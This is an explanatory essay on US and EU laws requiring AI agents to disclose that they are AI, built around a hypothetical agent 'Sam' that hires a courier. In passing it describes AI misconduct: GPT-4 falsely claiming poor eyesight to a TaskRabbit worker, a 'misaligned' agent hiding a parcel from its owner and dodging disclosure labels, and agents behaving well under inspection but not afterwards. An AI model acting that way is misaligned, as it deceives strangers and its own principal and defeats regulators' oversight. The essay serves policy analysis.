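That is a fair account of how the models work, but it leaves out part of the objection. The amended bill put the duty on the person who uses the bot, and the committee recognised in its analysis that people have a right not to be forced to speak. It also conceded that someone might tune a bot so closely to their own message that a rule for the bot would affect their rights.

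The committee's second, stronger reply was that a duty to disclose leaves a bot free to discuss any subject, and that courts review such duties less strictly than bans. The committee also saw an important public interest in letting people know whether they are talking to a human wherever they could be mistaken. This would probably be enough to defend the bill's use in customer service or hiring. It is less convincing for art. The amendments excluded obvious non-humans such as cartoon characters in video games, but a reasonable person could mistake a bot for a human in a work that depends on doubt about whether its author is human.

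### AB 410

Wilson's bill, AB 410, would have covered Sam. The last version, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), applied to any online account or application that a reasonable person could believe is human and whose output comes almost entirely from generative AI. Whoever used such a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure three things:

- The bot disclosed that it was a bot when it first contacted someone.
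- It answered truthfully if they asked.
- It did not try to mislead them about being a bot.

These duties did not depend on a sale, a vote or anybody's intent.

Sam's first message would have violated this rule in all three versions of the story. The word "ensure" would have mattered most in the misaligned version, because it would have made the importer responsible for her agent's failure to identify itself, even though she knew nothing about it. That responsibility alone would not have warned the courier, but it would have given the importer a reason to pick software that reliably identifies itself, and software companies a reason to build it. A thief deliberately using an agent would have had less reason to care about the rule.

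The bill left gaps as well. Its drafters meant to exempt bots that work under some human oversight, but the exemption relied on the word "autonomously", which the bill did not define. An importer who skimmed a list of outgoing messages each morning and clicked "approve" might have escaped the duty. The courier also would not have learned whom Sam was acting for or why the parcel had to move.

The Assembly passed the bill 77 to 2 in June 2025. *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for its July hearing, listed Microsoft among the supporters and no opponents, and the committee approved the bill 13 to 0. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, had opposed it in the Assembly because whistleblowers might one day use bots to protect their anonymity. But the group said it was open to extending the 2018 law to other kinds of deception, which might include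 deceptive hiring.

In August 2025 the California Senate Appropriations Committee placed AB 410 on its suspense file, a holding list for bills that may cost the state money. The committee's staff warned in their analysis, *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), that the new civil penalty could lead to more lawsuits and significant costs for the courts. LegiScan's *CA AB410* shows that the committee held the bill on 29 August 2025. The bill died when the two-year legislative session ended in 2026, so the 2018 wording is still the law.

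### Other American rules

None of the main disclosure rules elsewhere in the United States clearly covers a message like Sam's either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. But the laws that have passed mostly protect customers, or people who talk to an AI for company, and the courier is neither.

Twelve states have laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. All twelve require a clear notice that the user is talking to an AI, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

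Most of these laws cover only bots that act like humans and keep up a relationship over several conversations. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use a broader definition that includes any bot that simulates human conversation, which fits Sam. But all of the laws except Hawaii's exempt chatbots that businesses use for business purposes, and Hawaii's requires a continuing relationship. Washington's law has the strictest honesty rule, requiring the provider to prevent the chatbot from expressly claiming to be human to any user. A similar rule for gig work would have covered GPT-4's false claim about its eyesight.

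Utah and Maine have broader rules for commerce. Utah's 2024 law requires a business to disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI if the customer clearly asks. Maine's 2025 law requires a notice whenever a chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. Neither law depends on an intent to deceive, so both avoid the biggest weakness of California's law, but they protect only people who are buying something. Maine's would be a good model for a rule on task assignments if it protected workers as well as consumers.

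California adopted a similar rule in September 2026. *AB 1609* (GovBuddy, 2026) forbids businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue from presenting a customer service chatbot as human, and it requires a notice if a reasonable person would probably be misled. A customer who asks a large retailer's chatbot about her parcel is therefore entitled to know that she is talking to an AI, but the rule doesn't give the same right to a courier who takes instructions from one.

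The older rules on phone calls come closest to what someone unknowingly helping an AI would need. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone services, made robocalls with AI-generated voices illegal in February 2024, so an agent that phoned couriers in bulk could be breaking federal law even if it disclosed that it was an AI. California also regulates machines that dial numbers and play recordings. According to the Assembly committee's summary, a human voice must first introduce the call, state its nature and the name, address and phone number of the business behind it, and ask whether the person agrees to hear the recording. The caller must also disclose if the recording uses an artificial voice.

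If Sam told a courier all of that, including whom to call if something seemed wrong, the courier would know more than AB 410 would have required Sam to disclose. But the rule covers recordings, so it probably doesn't apply to an agent that has a phone conversation with one courier.

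## What does EU law require of an AI agent that contacts a stranger?

In Rotterdam, Sam should tell the courier in its first message that Sam is an AI. Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act makes the software company behind the agent responsible for this, regardless of what the tile importer intended. The European Commission's Guidelines add that the agent should name whoever it acts for, but they are non-binding and a court might not accept this.

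The courier could still end up without a notice. The company doesn't have to give him one if a human properly checked and sent the message. The importer probably doesn't breach Article 50 herself by switching the notice off. It is also unclear whether the duty covers an agent that nobody expected to contact anyone.

### A duty on whoever supplies the agent

The text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page requires providers to design AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" (humans, as opposed to companies) so that those people learn they are interacting with an AI. Article 50(5) requires the information to be clear and to reach people no later than the first interaction. The duty to inform people doesn't apply when it is obvious that they are interacting with an AI, or to systems that the law authorises for fighting crime.

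The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. In the courier's case, that is the software company. The importer only subscribes to the agent, so she is a deployer, someone who uses an AI system under their own authority for more than private purposes. Deployers have disclosure duties too, but the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, lists only four, and none covers a message to a courier. They apply to emotion recognition, sorting people by biometric features such as their faces, deepfakes, and AI-written text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed.

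Putting the duty on the provider avoids most of the problems with California's law. No one has to prove the importer's intent or decide whether the courier counts as a buyer, and the duty applies even if the whole message is true. It also covers private errands. Someone who has an agent send a courier for her forgotten keys has no duties as a deployer, but the European Commission points out in the Guidelines that the provider's duties remain. Agents already on sale got no grace period for this duty, so they too have had to identify themselves since 2 August 2026.

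In paragraph 30 of the Guidelines, the Commission breaks the duty into four conditions, and Sam's message appears to meet them all:

- **An AI system.** The message comes from an AI, which excludes simple programs such as out-of-office replies.
- **Intended to interact.** The system can hold a two-way exchange with a person. One message and one reply are enough, and the AI can be the side that starts.
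- **Directly.** The AI sends its own messages, usually in something close to real time.
- **With natural persons.** A human being is at the other end. Messages between two AI agents don't count unless their output is meant to reach a person.

### What the Commission asks of agents

The AI Act never uses the word "agent". According to Conventus Law, a legal publisher, the Commission considered adding the concept through the Digital Omnibus, a recent law that amends the Act, but decided not to. The Commission dealt with agents in the Guidelines instead. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, mentioned agents alongside chatbots in the Commission's press release of 20 July, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

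Developers of AI agents often can't predict whom their agents will contact. A chatbot's developer knows that people will chat with it, but a general-purpose agent may check invoices for one customer and hire couriers for another. In paragraph 31, the European Commission makes disclosure the default. If a provider can't reliably tell in advance whether its agent will deal with people directly, it should design the agent "at the architecture level", and instruct it, to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. This includes people acting for a company, so Sam would also have to identify itself if it wrote to the receptionist at Quay Street.

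Conventus Law called the draft of this rule a meaningful expansion, from requiring disclosure where interaction is certain to requiring it where interaction is plausible. DLA Piper's client guide *Show your work* (2026) describes the duty even more broadly, as applying wherever interaction is "possible", which is stricter than the Commission's wording. A software company that takes the guide literally will disclose more than it has to.

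The Commission wants both a design and an instruction, which matters a good deal to the courier. An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "always say that you are an AI", works only as long as the model follows it. A design could have ordinary software add a line to every outgoing message, whatever the model writes. The Commission doesn't explain what "architecture" means, so a provider might argue that a firmly worded prompt is enough. It probably isn't enough in the misaligned version of the story, where the agent hides a parcel from its owner. That agent may well ignore an instruction to say it is an AI, but it can't easily delete a line that other software adds after it has finished writing. It could still avoid the line by writing from somewhere else, such as one of the accounts it needs the SIM card for.

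Paragraph 31 also requires agents to disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting". This could help the courier more than anything else in the Guidelines, but its legal basis is weak. Article 50(1) is about informing people that they are interacting with an AI system, and it doesn't mention whom the system is acting for. The Commission appeals to accountability, which is a good reason to pass such a rule, but a provider facing a fine could reply that the legislators didn't pass it. The provider could add that the Commission itself leaves out this requirement four paragraphs later, where it sets out what a notice must convey.

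The Commission also doesn't say how precise the name has to be. The Barcelona posting that mentioned "my human David" identified a principal in some sense, but that would hardly help a worker or the police find him. A company name would be more useful, and "a customer of this platform" would be almost useless.

The agent must also tell the person instructing it that it is an AI, at key steps such as authorisation and reporting. The importer already knows that, and the rule doesn't require the agent to tell her that it has hired a courier.

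### What counts as a notice

Providers can choose their own method of disclosure. One of the European Commission's examples is an email from an AI agent with an AI label at the top, which is close to Sam's case. On a phone call, the agent has to say aloud at the start that it is an AI, and a distinctive tone is not enough. The Commission also suggests that agents prove their identity with verifiable credentials where they can.

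Sam could comply by opening with "I'm an AI agent working for a tile importer" and then asking about the parcel. Each new courier must get the notice, since the "first interaction" in Article 50(5) means that person's first. According to paragraph 142, people must be able to notice the information easily and distinguish it from its surroundings. A badge on Sam's profile page, two taps away from the message, would probably not meet this standard.

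Paragraph 38 lists methods that are not enough by themselves:

- a statement in the terms and conditions, a web address or the documentation
- a watermark or other hidden mark that only a machine can read
- a vague word such as "assistant", or a human-like presentation that could mislead people
- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI"
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models, the kind of AI behind most chatbots)

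Including the word "assistant" makes sense, because plenty of human assistants book couriers. "Sam, virtual assistant" would leave the courier unsure whether Sam is a person. The Commission doesn't ban human names, though, so "Sam" could stay if a clear notice came with it. Article 50(2) separately requires providers to add hidden marks to AI-generated content so that software can detect it, and since 2 December 2026 this has applied to older systems too. The courier can't see these marks when he reads a message on his phone.

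The gig platform may keep the courier from seeing the notice in time. If its app shows only the price and the two addresses until a courier accepts a job, even a good notice could reach him too late to matter. The Commission encourages intermediaries that merely pass on AI-generated content to preserve its labels, but Article 50 doesn't require them to. The software company should arguably anticipate this problem, since it has to get the notice to the courier in a form he will see, but it doesn't control the app.

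One prominent notice at the start will usually be enough. In paragraph 40, the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice or AI companionship, and where people need to keep track of what an agent is doing. DIHK, the association of German chambers of industry and commerce, supports the general aim in *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI regulation should be user-friendly*, but wants reminders only in high-risk cases because people stop reading notices they see constantly. The Commission also worries about this "banner blindness" but kept the reminders. The dispute hardly affects a courier who does one errand for Sam, but it would matter more to someone who gets twenty jobs a day from agents and has stopped reading their first lines.

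The agent must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks about its nature, or when the conversation suggests that the person is probably mistaken about it. The TaskRabbit worker's question about robots would have triggered this duty, and GPT-4's story about poor eyesight would have broken it. A less direct remark might also count. If the courier offered to hand the box to Sam in person, he would plainly be mistaken, and Sam would have to correct him. *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, an explanation for companies by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, includes the duty to answer honestly but omits the duty to correct a mistake without being asked. The duty to correct matters more for a courier, who has no reason to ask.

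### When an agent may stay silent

The exception for obvious cases probably won't excuse Sam. The European Commission takes its test from EU consumer law, which uses the standard of an average consumer who is reasonably well informed and careful. The provider must consider everyone who is likely to encounter the system, including people it didn't have in mind, and show that an average member of that group would find it obvious that they were dealing with an AI. Paragraph 45 limits the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", and someone who knows that AI agents exist may still not recognise one.

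Exempt systems include code-review chatbots that only professional developers can use and computer-controlled characters in single-player video games. But Sam has a human name, writes like a human and deals with the public. Providers should also take language and digital skills into account, and many couriers work in a second language. Lawyers will argue over what "obvious" means, according to a commentary in Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*. Still, a courier's case shouldn't be hard to decide.

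RentAHuman would be a harder case. Workers go there expecting AI clients, but people post jobs there too, and the site's labels are an unreliable guide to which is which, so a worker would still have considerable doubt about who posted a job. The exception also depends on who is reading. A coding tool doesn't have to disclose that it is an AI to the developer who opened it, but if it then posts a job, as one apparently did on RentAHuman, the workers who see the posting are a different audience.

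The exception for law enforcement could apply to the courier's case. One of the Commission's examples is an undercover AI agent. Police investigating a trade in stolen phones could have Sam hire couriers without disclosing that it is an AI, as long as a law authorises this and protects the rights of other people. An innocent courier could therefore do an errand for a police AI and have no right under Article 50 to find out. Other public authorities can use the exception on the same terms, but it doesn't cover ordinary uses of the same system or AI hotlines where the public reports crimes.

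The AI Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. In paragraph 21, the Commission gives the example of a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation, which wouldn't work if participants were told which one they were talking to. Research ethics and data protection rules still apply. If scientists repeated the Zurich experiment on Reddit in the EU with a system built only for that purpose, Article 50 wouldn't require them to label the comments.

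A repeat of the TaskRabbit test would probably get no such exemption. A company can test an AI system before release without complying with the Act, but paragraph 22 excludes tests in real-world conditions from this exception, and hiring a stranger on a public platform is surely such a test. The company also couldn't easily call the system a pure research tool if it planned to sell it.

### Ways around the duty

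**A human sends the message.** Suppose the agent drafts Sam's message and the importer reads it, changes the pay and presses send. The courier is then dealing with the importer. According to the European Commission, no disclosure is necessary when humans have "properly reviewed and sent" the AI's output and are the main people in the conversation. Disclosure is still required if a human could merely have stepped in.

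In its consultation response, *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Anwaltvereins* (2026), the German Bar Association called the draft helpful overall but found it unclear whether an interaction is still direct when a human only picks from replies that an AI suggests, or only watches and can intervene. The July text largely settles the second case, since the duty still applies when a human only watches. It is vaguer about picking. An importer who casually approves forty messages has in some sense sent them, but the Commission doesn't explain what reviewing them "properly" requires. It is stricter about the labelling of AI-written articles, where, as DLA Piper notes, a reviewer needs the time, knowledge and authority to change the text. Regulators could sensibly apply the same standard to messages.

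This gap worries me less than the others, because a human who has actually read the message knows about the parcel and the courier. The misuse version of the story could still happen, since a thief would be willing to press send, but the misaligned version couldn't happen in the same way.

The same condition also excludes people whom the AI reaches only through someone else. A RentAHuman worker who phoned the library for an automated client was in direct contact with that system, but the librarian spoke only to the worker. The librarian therefore had no right to a notice, even if an AI had written every question.

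**The deployer removes the notice.** The importer might tell the agent to sign as Sam and never mention AI. She would not be breaking Article 50(1), which applies only to providers. The software company, as the provider, must ensure that people get the notice whoever uses the agent, so it would be hard to defend an agent that drops the notice on request. But the Commission limits this responsibility to the system "as placed on the market". If the importer had to tamper with the software to remove the notice, the company could argue that the agent it sold did identify itself as AI.

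In that case there might be nobody to hold responsible, unless the tampering made the importer a provider. A company becomes a provider when it modifies an existing system and puts it into service under its own name. The Commission's example of such a modification is retraining the system on new data. Changing a prompt is a much smaller modification, and "Sam" isn't the firm's name, but a court could rule either way.

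Other laws help only a little. Article 50(6) leaves in place any other transparency duties that EU or national law puts on deployers. EU law on unfair commercial practices protects consumers from misleading businesses, but it probably doesn't protect the courier, because he is selling a service. Another rule in the AI Act may eventually help: deployers of high-risk systems that make or support decisions about people must tell them so, and the Act's high-risk list includes systems for recruiting and selecting workers. A general office agent isn't a recruitment tool, though, because what matters is the purpose for which the provider supplies it, even if choosing a courier from a list is a bit like selecting a worker.

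Open-source AI systems are not exempt from Article 50. Under paragraph 24, however, the article does not apply to suppliers of components that aren't AI systems in themselves, such as models, datasets or connecting software. The Commission only encourages these suppliers to build in disclosure. Someone who assembles an agent from free components becomes its provider if they put it into service under their own name.

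This is reasonable for a company that builds its own customer-service agent, but much less useful against a thief. In the misuse version, the importer could download a model and a free agent program, and she would be the only person with a duty to make Sam honest about being an AI. Model developers are the obvious people to ask for help, because they could at least train an open model to admit that it is an AI. For the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the Commission suggests that such measures may be part of the developer's existing duty to reduce that risk.

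**A provider outside the EU can have the same duty.** A software company in Texas that sells its agent in the Netherlands has the same duty as a Dutch one. It may also have the duty if it doesn't sell there but people in the EU receive the agent's output. Paragraph 10 makes an allowance for use that is incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised. Suppose the Texan company sells its agent only in the United States, and a Sacramento firm uses it to hire a courier in Rotterdam. The company could say, perhaps correctly, that it never foresaw this. That claim would be weaker if it advertised the agent as able to hire people anywhere. Either way, the Commission leaves authorities free to treat the agent's output as non-compliant.

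### Contact that nobody intended

Much of the courier's protection so far comes from the Guidelines rather than the Act, and the European Commission itself notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, in its commentary *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*, the Irish law firm William Fry expects national authorities to follow the Guidelines closely and to justify any departure.

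The Guidelines also seem to have started to apply about three months after the duties they explain. The European Commission's *Consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations under the AI Act* (2026) ran from 8 May to 3 June, and the Commission approved the text on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties began. The Commission's covering note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), explained that the Guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once every translation was ready. The Commission's download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), was last updated on 5 November and offers 23 language versions.

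DIHK asked the Commission not to extend the Act's duties to further actors without a binding legal basis. Paragraph 31 raises a similar question about agents because it widens an existing actor's duties. The Act covers AI systems "intended to interact directly" with people, while the Commission covers agents "capable" of it and asks them to disclose wherever contact is reasonably likely. The difference usually won't matter. The software company offered a connection to a gig platform, which is meant for messaging workers, and the importer connected Sam to it. In the misaligned version, nobody intended Sam to contact this courier about this parcel, but contact with couriers was foreseeable. The missing notice would therefore still be the company's failure, whereas California's law would hold nobody responsible in the same situation.

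The disclosure duty may not apply if the provider never meant the agent to contact anyone. For example, a provider might build a program only to reconcile invoices and give it a web browser to download bank statements. If the program used the browser to register on a gig platform and hire a courier, the provider could argue that contact was neither intended nor reasonably likely. The wording of the Act would support that argument, and paragraph 31 might too. A regulator could answer that any agent with an open web browser can reach people, and that every developer now knows this. I think the regulator's argument is better policy, but the provider's is a better reading of the word "intended". Until the Court of Justice decides, a cautious provider would add the notice to anything that can send a message, since doing so takes little work. But providers that never expected their programs to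 contact strangers are the least likely to think of adding it.

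## Who enforces these duties, and have they been enforced?

Public prosecutors in California could probably enforce the state's bot law, but there is no sign that any has done so since it took effect in 2019. In the EU, national authorities and the European Commission's AI Office can fine a software company whose agent fails to identify itself. Those duties have applied for only four months, so it is too early to judge them. Both systems depend on somebody noticing an undisclosed agent, and the courier has no reason to look for one.

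### A ban without an enforcer

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes deceptive use of a bot unlawful, but neither it nor the three sections around it set a penalty or name anyone to enforce the ban. In *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure*, a winter 2019 article for the Association of Business Trial Lawyers (ABTL), Los Angeles litigator Richard Schwartz concluded that a court would probably not let someone misled by a bot sue under the new law.

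Schwartz relied on *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino*, a 2010 case about a section of California's Labor Code that also banned something without providing a way to enforce it. The state Supreme Court asked whether the Legislature had shown any intention to let private people sue. It found strong evidence that the Legislature had not, because the Legislature's own analysts never mentioned private lawsuits. Schwartz found that the bot law's legislative history didn't mention them either. Its only hint about enforcement was a budget estimate that the state Department of Justice would spend tens of thousands of dollars investigating and prosecuting violations, which he took to mean less than one full-time lawyer.

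California's Unfair Competition Law partly fills the gap. This law bans unlawful business practices, so a business that breaks the bot law can face a claim under it as well. Davis Wright Tremaine expected the Attorney General, and perhaps district and city attorneys, to use this route, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation and court orders to stop the practice. Because the Unfair Competition Law is about business, it is a poor fit for the part of the bot law that concerns votes.

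Private plaintiffs can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but only for a court order or restitution, which is the return of money the business took from them. Since 2004 they have had to show that they lost money or property. The law might help a customer who bought something worthless from a bot, but it doesn't help the courier, because Sam paid him the $45 it promised.

Schwartz thought that anyone with a good case under the bot law could probably also sue for fraud, since the only extra thing to prove would be that they reasonably relied on the lie. But the courier would still need a loss to claim for. In the misuse version, he might have one if the police stopped him with a box of stolen phones and he had to pay a lawyer.

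The $2,500 penalty matters only when there are many violations. An agency whose agent deceived 400 couriers could owe $1 million if a court counted each courier as one violation. A tile importer who hired one courier would owe at most $2,500, which is less than the cost of investigating her.

### Seven years without a known case

Web searches turn up no government enforcement action or private suit under section 17941 since July 2019. They would miss a court case without press coverage, or a matter that a prosecutor settled quietly with a warning letter. Still, a first case would probably have attracted attention, because this was the first law of its kind in the United States and several law firms wrote to their clients about it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine predicted that governments and individuals would try to enforce the law despite the difficulty of proving intent, but so far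 that prediction seems to have been wrong.

Schwartz came closer when he called the law's wording unclear and doubted that it would do more than repeat the existing duty not to defraud people. Courts clarify a statute by deciding cases under it, and they do not appear to have settled one of his doubts from 2019, about accounts that software and employees share.

Other critics thought the problem was the definition of "bot". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* warned that a definition based purely on automation would cover many harmless tools. This was a fair criticism of several early bills, but newer texts such as AB 410 and Maine's law largely avoid the problem. Defining a bot therefore no longer looks like the main obstacle, at least for agents such as Sam.

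The law may have had some effect despite the lack of cases. *I Am Robot* (2019), by the law firm Perkins Coie, urged businesses to have compliance procedures ready by July of that year and noted that a company often can't tell whether the person it is messaging is in California. The easiest solution is to label the bot for everybody, and some companies may well have done so. But a business that asks a law firm about its chatbot is not the kind of operator the courier has to worry about.

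### Letting people sue for themselves

AB 410 would have let the Attorney General, district attorneys, county counsel, city attorneys and city prosecutors seek a court order or a civil penalty of $1,000 per violation. That penalty is lower than the $2,500 available through the Unfair Competition Law, but it would have been much easier to obtain because prosecutors would not have had to prove intent.

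Small cases could still cost more to bring than they recovered in penalties. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a courtroom costs about $1,000 an hour to run, so the penalty for one undisclosed message would have paid for one hour in court. The committee estimated that the Department of Justice would spend at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year if it hired staff for these cases, and probably nothing if it brought none. The committee left both possibilities open.

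California took a different approach to companion chatbots with SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater (National Law Review, *When AI Feels Human*, 2026). The operator also has to pay reasonable lawyers' fees. Otherwise, few lawyers would take a case worth $1,000.

The courier can't use SB 243, since it doesn't cover bots that businesses use for their own operations. If he had a similar right, his claim would be worth more than twenty times what Sam paid him. But he would have to show an injury, and National Law Review predicts that lawyers will dispute what counts as one. He was paid in full and carried tile samples, so his claim would be weak even if Sam had lied to him outright.

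There is good evidence that people sue when they have the right to. *Appellate Guidance Needed On California Chatbot Litigation* (Stiehl, Canter and Ferver, 2025) describes waves of lawsuits against website owners under the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 telephone wiretapping law. The plaintiffs allege that the owners help other companies spy on visitors through chatbots. Courts have disagreed about whether these claims should survive the first stage of a lawsuit.

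Eliza Taylor brought one of these suits after she called Domino's to order a pizza and an AI assistant from ConverseNow answered. She alleged that ConverseNow had intercepted and recorded her call, and in August 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025). Her claim was about the recording, and the wiretap law would not have helped her if she had complained only that she mistook the assistant for a human.

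Private lawyers have filed many chatbot lawsuits under a law written for telephones, while California's bot law seems to have gone unused. A private right to sue over undisclosed AI agents would probably also produce cases, but mostly against businesses with a known address and money to pay. It would do little about a thief whom a courier can't identify.

### Federal pressure on the states

No federal statute currently stops California from enforcing its bot law or passing a stronger one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how the Trump administration has tried to discourage state AI laws by other means. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some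 federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that federal rules can override a conflicting state AI law.

EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws. It has the stronger argument about the president, because an executive order can tell federal lawyers to sue but can't repeal a state statute. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI.

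However, legal pressure can weaken a state law without a court ruling. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado over its 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled on the lawsuits, the state replaced the law with a weaker one. EPIC objected that the new version drops many safety and testing requirements. The new law consists mainly of duties to notify people, so disclosure rules may be among the easier AI laws for a state to keep.

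The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosing risks, outside audits and reporting incidents. It would leave alone the rules for people who deploy or use AI, so it should not affect California's bot law, which applies to whoever uses the bot. A state law modelled on the EU's, which puts the duty on the developer, would be slightly more likely to be blocked, though the sponsors probably don't count telling people they are dealing with an AI as disclosing a risk. Trahan also wants the bill to set only a minimum, so that states could keep stricter laws.

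### Fines and complaints in the EU

Three kinds of body enforce Article 50, according to the European Commission's Guidelines. The AI Office is responsible when the same company provides both the AI system and the general-purpose model it runs on. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the EU's own institutions. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale follow EU rules, handle everything else. A national authority would handle Sam's case if the software company built Sam on another developer's model, but the AI Office would handle it if the company selling the agent had also developed the model.

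These bodies can act on their own initiative or after a complaint. Anyone affected can complain, and so can any other person or organisation with grounds to think that somebody has broken the rules. A couriers' union could therefore complain using messages that its members had collected, even if no single courier was sure about his own client. This is an advantage over California, where a private person must have lost money to bring a case, although a fine would not compensate the courier.

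The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could owe up to €60 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could owe up to €60,000. When setting a fine, the authority has to consider how serious and how long the breach was, whether it was intentional or negligent, and how well the company cooperated.

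In the misaligned version of the courier's story, the software company never wanted Sam to hide anything. It could still be fined for leaving out the notice, though presumably less than a company that did so on purpose. That gives it a reason to build the notice in before anything goes wrong. The start-up's lower maximum fine weakens this incentive, and small companies can now build agents on other people's models fairly easily.

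The Commission has also tried to make compliance easier to check through a code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content, which companies can sign. If the Commission finds the code adequate, regulators will focus on whether signatories follow it. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information. The code does not cover the duty to identify an AI agent, so a regulator would have to judge Sam's notice against the Act itself, with help from the Guidelines.

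### Why regulators may never hear about Sam

Most complaints come from people who feel wronged. The courier did an easy job, was paid on time and thinks he dealt with a busy person named Sam, so he sees nothing to report, even in the versions where the parcel is part of a crime.

Asking couriers to report their suspicions would not solve this. Using the invented figures from earlier, about eight in nine of the clients they reported would be human. A small authority could not investigate them all, and many innocent clients would have to prove that they are real people.

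The message is poor evidence of whether an AI wrote it. Software can hide a mark in AI-written text by slightly favouring some words over others, and a detector that knows the pattern can find it. This works best in long passages where the model can choose among many possible wordings. Sam's message has a little over fifty words, and the errand determines most of them. Any mark in the file's hidden data would probably disappear when the gig platform copies the text into its app. An operator who wants to avoid detection can also have a second program reword the message.

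Better evidence exists elsewhere. The platform's records may show whether software or a person posted the job, the agent's provider may keep logs, and the payment card can be traced to the tile importer. But an investigator has to know which account to ask about, and the records may be wrong, as RentAHuman's client labels were.

Finding the account may not identify the operator either. A thief can register under a false name, pay with someone else's card and run the agent from a country that won't help investigators. EU authorities can treat a foreign system's output as non-compliant, but that power is of limited use if nobody knows whose system it is.

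European regulators can test a product without waiting for a complaint, because Article 50(1) concerns how the product is designed. The EU's general law on market surveillance, Regulation 2019/1020, allows inspectors to buy samples under a cover identity. An inspector could subscribe to the agent, connect it to a gig account, tell it to have a parcel moved and arrange for a colleague to be the courier. If the colleague received no notice, the authority would have evidence without having to find a victim. The inspector could then ask the agent to leave the notice out and see whether it obeyed.

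Such tests would work well against a careless software company. They would be less reliable against a misaligned agent, which might behave properly during a test but not afterwards, and they would miss a thief who built her own agent from free components. California's prosecutors could also pose as couriers, but under the 2018 law they would still have to prove what the importer intended.

In its analysis of AB 410, the Assembly committee acknowledged that bad actors would probably not disclose their bots, but hoped that notices from everyone else would make people more alert. Notices may have that effect on customers who see one every week, but the argument is weaker for couriers, who might come to assume that any message without a notice comes from a human.

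### What happened with robocalls

Automated phone calls are the best comparison, because the United States has long had strict rules on them and regulators enforce those rules. Federal law bans most robocalls to mobile phones unless the person has agreed to them in advance. Deceptive political robocalls have led to significant fines, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). In early 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to suggest they skip the primary. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issued its ruling against AI voices within weeks.

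Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* reported in November 2026 that billions of illegal calls still reached Americans every month, and that attorneys general were still suggesting ways for the FCC to curb them. There might be even more calls without the fines. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, described the consent rule to the Associated Press as a major deterrent.

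He was responding to the Club for Growth, a conservative group that had asked the FCC to relax it and let political organisations make unsolicited calls with artificial or prerecorded voices. The group argued that the current rules are outdated and restrict free speech. The FCC was considering the request in October 2026. The effect of a disclosure rule depends on whether the agency in charge wants to enforce it.

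Undisclosed agents are harder to police than robocalls in some ways. People usually recognize and resent robocalls, and a caller who dials thousands of numbers leaves a pattern in the phone companies' records. Sam sent one polite message to a man who was looking for work. But Sam also needed a gig platform account and a way to pay, which are harder to fake in large numbers than phone numbers. The platform is therefore in the best position to notice agents, though neither California's bot law nor Article 50 requires it to check for them.

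## Will an AI system say that it is one when asked?

An AI system will usually say that it is an AI if its operator hasn't given it a character to play. If it has been given a name and a personality, it often won't, and if the operator has told it not to, it almost never will. The courier could therefore ask Sam directly and still think Sam is human. None of the tests behind these findings involved an AI hiring anyone, and the newest models tested date from the first half of 2026.

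### Building disclosure into the model

In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, propose that a model should plainly state that it is an AI whenever someone directly asks. An operator could still choose the model's name, its tone and the app it runs in, but this behavior would be built into the model itself.

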